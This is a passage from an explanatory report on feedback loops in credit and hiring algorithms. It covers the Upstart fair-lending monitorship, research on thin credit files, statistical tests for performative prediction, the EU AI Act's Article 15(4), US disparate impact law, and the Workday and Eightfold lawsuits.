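Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 90% limit and a test before every model update, but rejected the monitor's standard for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes the resulting deadlock.

As a simplified example of the disagreement, suppose an analyst tests Upstart's model on five sets of loans and gets errors of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. An alternative model's error is 5 points higher on every set.

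- Upstart compares the models set by set. The alternative is worse every time, so it fails.
- The monitor looks at how precisely the tests measure the existing model's average error. The average is 100, with a standard error of about 7, so an alternative with an average of 105 is within the likely range and passes.

Upstart's method is better for testing whether the alternative is less accurate, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters in practice. The monitor's range isn't ideal for that either, because it narrows when the analyst uses more test sets. The range was 10 points with the monitor's five test sets and would have been about 5 points with 15. Model 2 would have passed with either range, but only just with the narrower one.

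The monitor had more direct evidence that small differences may not last. It trained a simpler version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simpler version's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. But the monitor had used some later data to choose which features to remove from the alternative, and this could have affected the result.

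Lenders design their models to be as accurate as possible, so most alternatives will be slightly less accurate. Relman Colfax warns that a lender unwilling to accept any loss of accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model. The firm acknowledges that a court might side with Upstart.

According to a statement on Upstart's investor site, the monitor's approach would have reduced accuracy unacceptably. Upstart offered its own method for finding alternatives, but the monitor didn't verify how well it worked. The company planned to use this method when a group's approval rate fell below 80% of the comparison group's, or when the model both failed the 90% test and overestimated a group's risk. It cited operating costs as the reason for not using the method more widely.

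### What the monitor couldn't follow

Upstart's lending system has the main conditions for a feedback loop. Upstart (2020) told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, that every loan made through its platform helps train the model its partner lenders share. If that model wrongly rejects an applicant, all of the lenders can therefore miss the information that would correct the mistake.

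The monitorship doesn't show whether this happened. The approval gap persisted for at least a year, but the public reports omit the exact ratios, so readers can't tell whether the gap grew or shrank. Even with those figures, the cause of any change would be unclear, as with New York's audits. The monitor also estimated applicants' race and didn't study marketing, which could have affected who applied.

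Frequent updates make such systems hard to supervise. The CFPB gave Upstart a "no-action letter" that protected it from fair-lending charges over its algorithm, but later withdrew the letter at Upstart's request because the company wanted to change its models.

### Why thin credit files lead to refusals

Upstart blamed the approval gap partly on "decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", in a statement reported by National Mortgage News (*Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*). Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, offer some support for this explanation, though they studied mortgages and a different scoring system, VantageScore 3.0. They used credit records for 50 million US consumers to test how well this common credit score predicts default.

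To include people who were refused a mortgage, the researchers checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan. Data on these loans fills most of the gap, but a refusal may affect how someone manages their other debts, because they don't have a mortgage to pay.

The score's accuracy is how often it ranks a defaulter as riskier than someone who doesn't default. Accuracy was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. It was 72% for people with one or two accounts on file and 85% for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

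Blattner and Nelson trained several models on 364,979 applicants, including separate models for each group, but the difference in accuracy between groups barely changed. They estimate that short credit histories, past defaults and a lack of varied loans explain 46% to 53% of this difference. Most of the rest was among people with no past defaults, perhaps because their incomes were less stable and a first default was harder to predict.

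Less accurate scores can reduce approvals even if they don't overstate risk on average. Suppose half of a group has a 5% chance of default and the other half has a 25% chance, and a lender accepts a risk of up to 10%. A score labels each person as safe or risky. If it is right 80% of the time, people labelled safe have an average default risk of 9%, and the lender approves them. If it is right only 70% of the time, their average risk is 11%, and the lender refuses everyone in the group.

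To estimate the effect in the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky borderline applicants were. US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer areas, and banks tend to lend more just before an examination. The default rate on these extra loans therefore shows how risky applicants just below the usual cutoff are. That rate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, which gives no clear sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

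The researchers combined these figures with a model of how lenders use credit scores and other information. They estimate that making scores equally accurate would raise minority applicants' approval rate by 8 percentage points and close about half the gap. Nearly half the increase would come from fewer mistaken refusals. For low-income applicants the gain would be only 0.8 percentage points, partly because better scores would also identify more applicants who were too risky. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including competitive lenders and normally distributed risk.

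### Does refusal keep the file thin?

A refusal could prevent an applicant from building the record they need for a more accurate score, making another refusal more likely. Blattner and Nelson call this possible loop "credit score hysteresis", after the economic term for unemployment that persists when its original cause has gone. They measure the link between thin files and inaccurate scores and use a model to estimate how inaccurate scores affect approvals, but they don't measure whether refusals keep files thin.

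The missing step is plausible but may be weak for many people. Someone refused a mortgage can still build a record with a credit card or car loan, as most of the applicants in the study had done. A new loan may not improve the score's accuracy, either. Accuracy was 72% for people with a past severe default, the same as for people with only one or two accounts. A loan that the borrower can't repay lengthens the file and lowers the score without making the score more useful.

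Exploration would also help less here than in band B, where the lender was wrong about the whole group. With thin files, the lender may already know the group's average risk but be unable to tell which members are riskier. Fifty trial loans would add only to the files of the 50 people who received them.

The examinations that temporarily increase bank lending could help measure the missing step. Researchers could compare the later credit files of people who applied just before an examination with those of similar people who applied at other times. If the extra loans led to fuller files, more accurate scores and further approvals, that would be evidence for the whole loop.

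## Testing a running system for feedback, and what the law requires

Suppose a lender's default rate rises in the year after it adopts a new model. The model may have caused the rise by charging some borrowers more, but a recession or an advertising campaign that attracted riskier applicants could also have caused it. To show feedback, the lender has to rule out these other causes and then check whether the changed data altered the next model.

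### Why drift alarms are not enough

Drift detectors are programs that raise an alarm when incoming data change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two common ones on simulated data in which certain predictions made similar cases more frequent. ADWIN reliably detected all but the weakest changes caused by the deployed model, but it can't distinguish them from changes with other causes. DDM raises an alarm only when the model's error rate goes up. It never detected the feedback, because self-fulfilling predictions, like the one behind band B's high interest rate, can lower the error rate.

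Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a test that replaces some of the model's predictions with a checkerboard pattern. Applied to lending, it would work as follows:

1. The analyst divides a feature such as income into bands and predicts "safe" and "risky" for alternate bands, whatever the model would have said.
2. After a fixed number of applicants, 1,000 in most of the experiments, the two predictions swap places.
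3. The analyst measures how the mix of applicants changes between the start and end of each period.
4. A statistical test compares the changes that followed correct predictions with those that followed incorrect ones.

A recession's timing doesn't depend on the swaps, so its effects should largely cancel out. The test can still fail if outside shocks come more often than the swaps, or if a group's income drifts from one band to the next during a period. In runs without feedback, it raised a false alarm up to 20% of the time, although the researchers had set the statistical test to allow only 1%. It did very well on a set of loan records with simulated feedback, but failed on credit card records in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class.

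The test works best before the deployed model has stabilized. A performatively stable model produces the same population in every round, so there is no drift to detect. An ordinary drift detector would probably raise no alarm for a lender that had been charging band B the high rate for years.

### Assigning predictions at random

An institution can test whether predictions affect outcomes by assigning the predictions at random. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) give one prediction to half the people in a trial and the other prediction to the rest, treat everyone accordingly and compare the outcomes. Comparing the people a model calls safe with those it calls risky wouldn't work, because the model separates people who already differ.

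They estimate the number of people needed in each group as

N = χ² × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where a and b are the rates of the outcome under the two predictions, and χ² is 3.84 for the usual 5% significance level. The formula finds the sample size at which a typical result would only just be significant, so a trial of that size would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting the effect four times in five takes roughly twice as many people.

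| Rates under the two predictions | People per group by the formula | People per group to detect the effect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% repay (band B at the two interest rates) | 40 | 80 |
| 80% and 70% repay | 140 | 290 |
| 12% and 9.5% go to collection (about the effect of the South African promise) | 1,180 | 2,400 |
| 80% and 79% repay | 12,500 | 25,600 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the trial an institution can afford. A lender that randomised 200 loans could detect an effect as large as band B's, but it would probably miss a 10-point effect.

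The test needs an outcome that can be observed under both predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl's credit example uses insolvency, which a lender could in principle observe whether or not it made the loan. Repayment can be observed only if someone lends, so a lender measuring repayment could use the test to compare interest rates but not to compare lending with refusing. The test can also miss effects that cancel out. If predicting failure motivates some pupils and discourages as many others, the average result stays the same. Loans also take months or years to produce outcomes, and Gower-Winter and Krempl leave such delays to future work.

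They found no dataset built to study outcome performativity, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test detected an effect of position in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. This shows that the test can work on real data, although an item's position is a decision about display rather than a prediction about a person.

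### What existing records can reveal

Randomised trials cost money, so a lender would rather use the records it already has. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) worked out when those records are enough. They train a second model to predict the outcome from an applicant's features and the prediction the applicant received. The analyst can then enter a different prediction and see how the expected outcome changes.

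A deployed model normally gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Let x be an applicant's income score and p the prediction, and suppose the outcome is 0.5x + 0.3p. If the model predicts p = x, every outcome equals 0.8x. The records would look the same if income had all of the effect or if the prediction did, and collecting more of them won't help.

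Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that an analyst can use records to separate the two effects in three situations. In the most reliable one, the predictions contain some randomness, perhaps because the institution adds noise to protect privacy. Similar applicants then receive different predictions, and the analyst can evaluate any new model whose predictions for each kind of applicant are ones the old model sometimes made. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that regulation currently prevents them from observing random interest rates in lending, though the South African lender assigned rates at random in 2003.

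The records may also be enough if the deployed model is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. If the model predicts p = x², the outcome is 0.5x + 0.3x². An analyst who assumes that income itself has a straight-line effect can attribute the curve to the prediction. But if the effect of income is curved, the analyst will attribute too much or too little to the prediction, and the records won't reveal the mistake.

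In the last situation, predictions fall into a few categories. If a lender charges a higher rate below a predicted repayment chance of 70%, and repayment drops sharply between people at 70.1% and people at 69.9%, the rate is the likely cause. This comparison measures the effect only near the cutoff. To extend it to other borrowers, the analyst has to assume that the rate affects everyone equally. If the lender refuses everyone below 70%, the analyst has no repayment data from that group to compare.

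The researchers tested this on US census records to which they had added an artificial effect. When none of the three conditions held, using the logged predictions gave worse forecasts than ignoring them. When one held, the forecasts were about as accurate as those of a model trained on data from the new system. Even a little random noise was enough to achieve this accuracy. The theory assumes that predictions don't change people's features and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome, so it doesn't cover gaming or cases like the Texas students displaced by others who changed schools.

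### German job seekers, real and simulated

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves upper limits on how much worse a model can perform on a wider population than on the sample it learned from, when its predictions have changed the sample, the population or both. Many institutions have no record of their past predictions, which limits what the researchers can conclude from their example of job seekers in Germany.

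In their first calculation, Rodemann and colleagues use real records from a 2% sample of German labour market histories, covering 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Fourteen days later, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). The researchers treat these changes as the response to a model that assigns people to job training. They calculate with 95% confidence that the retrained model's error on the wider population exceeds its error on the sample by at most 0.3. On the same scale, predicting a 50% chance for everyone gives an error of 0.69.

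The data contain no predictions, so the 1,816 changes cannot be linked to any. The calculation also counts people whose records changed for unrelated reasons, and it would still give 0.3 if every change had such a reason.

The second calculation also simulates the decisions and their effects. It assigns between 1% and 50% of another 41,585 people to training, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and assumes that everyone trained finds a job. The upper limit on the model's error rose as more people received training. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. They present both calculations as illustrations of the mathematics, since a real application would need the missing predictions.

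### Uncertainty that carries over

Even a lender that has recorded everything could be too confident in its results after several rounds of retraining. A chance error in one model changes the population, which then supplies the data for the next model. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show how to account for this. For a model with one parameter, their result is approximately

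variance of the next model = g² × variance of the current model + sampling variance

where g is how far the next model moves when the current one moves by one unit. In the biased-coin example, g is 0.1 and the inherited error adds only 1% to the variance. If g is 0.9, the variance eventually reaches 5.3 times the sampling variance, so the true margin of error is 2.3 times what a conventional calculation would give.

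Gao and colleagues tested this in a simulated lending market where high interest rates drive away safer borrowers. With g at about 0.57, after 20 rounds, conventional 95% intervals contained the right value only 89% of the time, compared with 95% for the corrected intervals. In a market with very weak feedback, the correction made no difference.

Estimating g can also test for feedback, since it measures how strongly one model influences the next. In Gao and colleagues' method, a lender that doesn't know how the population responds also deploys slightly altered versions of its model, one for each parameter, and collects new outcomes from each. A model with 50 parameters would need 50 extra deployments per round. The method also assumes that only the model changes the population. Running all the versions at once on randomly chosen applicants would reduce this problem, because a recession would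 affect the results of every version.

### Why one audit can't show feedback

Each of these tests needs data that a company would have to plan to collect.

| Test | Data required | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard predictions | Deliberately altered predictions, swapped regularly, and dated records of who applies | Whether predictions change who applies |
| Random predictions | Outcomes for people randomly given each prediction | Whether predictions change outcomes |
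| Logged predictions | Features, predictions and outcomes, with randomness or one of the other two conditions | Whether predictions change outcomes |
| Inference across deployments | New outcomes in every round, usually with slightly altered models | How strongly one model influences the next |

A typical hiring audit, such as those published in New York, has no individual predictions, job performance records or random variation, so even repeating it every year wouldn't supply what these tests need.

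To allow a proper test, a company would have to record each applicant's features at the time, the model version, the score, the decision and the terms offered, and add the outcome later. It would also have to keep every training set. An analyst could then fit the next model twice, once with and once without the records that the previous model's decisions had affected. If both versions would make the same decisions, there is no feedback loop through those records.

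### The European duty to address feedback

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops of this kind.

The Act's high-risk uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, assessing people's creditworthiness, and deciding admission to educational institutions. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. That exclusion could cover a system like the one Pombal and colleagues studied, which trained new models to treat wrongly blocked applicants as fraudsters.

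The article's phrases "continue to learn" and "biased" both leave room for argument. A model that updates itself every night clearly continues to learn, but a vendor that trains a replacement each year could say it is selling a new system. And "biased" may not cover every persistent error. The lender's mistake about band B would be easier to challenge if the band were mostly people from one ethnic group than if it were people with unusual credit histories.

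The article requires developers to act against feedback but doesn't specify how to test for it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies to keep those logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Most loans last much longer than that, so a lender that kept its logs for only the minimum period could delete the predictions before it knew who had repaid.

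As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so whether a company must already comply depends on the amended timetable.

New York City's law requires much less. An employer can comply with it using ratios calculated from a vendor's pooled data, and those ratios don't measure what the system will learn next. A system could therefore meet the city's requirements while narrowing its own training data every year.

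### Disparate impact in the United States

US law has no general equivalent of Article 15(4). The closest is the principle of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without sufficient justification. A feedback loop that widened the gap between groups could violate this principle, but plaintiffs would challenge the gap itself and wouldn't need to prove that a feedback loop caused it.

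The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, moved to close its pending complaints of this kind. But Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, so an executive order can't repeal it, and applicants can still sue.

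In credit, the legal basis is in dispute. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to declare that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. On that reading, the Act would give a lender no reason to run the kind of search for less discriminatory models that Relman Colfax ran at Upstart. Mortgage applicants have separate protection under the Fair Housing Act.

State laws face challenges too. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, arguing that a duty to avoid "differential treatment or impact" compels speech, and the US Justice Department joined the case. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a federal judge suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026, at both sides' request, until the court rules on xAI's forthcoming motion for a preliminary injunction.

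### Mobley v. Workday

With federal agencies less active, private lawsuits have become the main way to challenge hiring systems. The best known is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. He alleges that companies using Workday rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies discriminating and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

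The court has so far mainly decided which claims can go ahead. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing, 2026) explains that a company asking a court to dismiss a claim is arguing that the claim would fail even if everything in the complaint were true. A judge's refusal to dismiss it therefore doesn't mean the allegations are true.

In an early ruling, the court accepted that Workday could plausibly count as the employers' "agent", because they may have delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* says the conclusion relied heavily on how much the software allegedly decided by itself. The more autonomous a selection system is, the harder it may be for its vendor to leave all the responsibility to its customers.

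On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the latest complaint against Workday proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs can sue under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and operates its screening tools there. One plaintiff can also pursue a disability claim. According to HR Dive, she alleges that the software screened her out because of patterns linked to medical leave and treatment. The judge dismissed some other claims, including one about Asian American applicants that Sellers says failed on procedural grounds.

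On 6 July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

Sellers also reports, citing court filings, that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software during the relevant period. This figure counts applications, not people, and doesn't show how many of the rejections an AI tool had recommended.

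Workday's records could reveal a lot about feedback. They might show how the same person scored with many employers, whether those employers shared a model, and how scores changed between versions of the system. With the applicants' later work histories, researchers could study whether the system repeatedly missed people who did well elsewhere. Workday may not have those histories, since employers hold the performance records.

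The plaintiffs may not even get the scores. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Duane Morris, a law firm that represents employers, describes a ruling that restricted access to bias tests and applicant data. The court did order Workday to hand over two sets of equal-opportunity compliance documents, which it considered relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities. One set consists of EEO-1 reports, which count a company's employees by race, sex and type of job. These reports don't include scores or rejected applicants, so they can't show how one model's decisions affected the next model.

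### Kistler v. Eightfold

Two job applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring platform, in a California state court on 20 January 2026 over what applicants are entitled to know. The case is now in federal court. According to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* (2026), they allege that without their knowledge, Eightfold compiled social media profiles, location data and records of internet use to estimate their "likelihood of success" in a job. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the system allegedly labelled people "team player" or "introvert" before any human read their applications.

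The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that gives people the right to see and dispute reports that agencies compile about them. In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

If the plaintiffs' reading of the law prevailed, applicants could check the information behind their scores and correct mistakes before those mistakes led to more rejections. Evidence from the case could also show which data Eightfold uses and whether it reuses them across employers. But correcting applicants' records would not fix wrong predictions made from accurate records. Every member of band B could have an accurate credit history and still be refused, because the lender was wrong about how people with such histories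 repay.
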